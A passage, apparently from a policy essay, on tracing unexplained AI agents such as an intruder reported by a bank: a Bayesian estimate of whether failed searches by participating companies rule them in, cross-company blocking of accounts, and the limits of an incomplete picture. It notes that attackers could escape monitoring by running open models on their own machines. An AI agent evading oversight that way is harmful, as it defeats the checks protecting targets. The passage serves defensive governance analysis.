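Searches that find nothing could also help narrow down where an agent came from. Suppose 60 per cent of unexplained agents belong to participating companies or their customers, and the companies' searches find nine out of ten of these. If a bank reports an intruder and every search fails, the probability that it belongs to a participant or a participant's customer falls from 60 per cent to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40), or about 13 per cent. The bank would then have good reason to look outside the group. This works only if the companies search thoroughly and answer honestly, and even then they might miss an attacker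 that had broken into a participant's systems.

Agents outside the scheme sometimes have to deal with companies in it. One that runs on private hardware may still need an email account, a payment service or a target's website. Those companies could compare their records and block its accounts.

An incomplete picture could not be used to rule out dangerous agents elsewhere, and its trends could be misleading. For example, if participating companies became good at catching harmful agents, attackers might switch to running open models on their own machines. The number of harmful agents in the picture would then fall while the number of attacks stayed the same.
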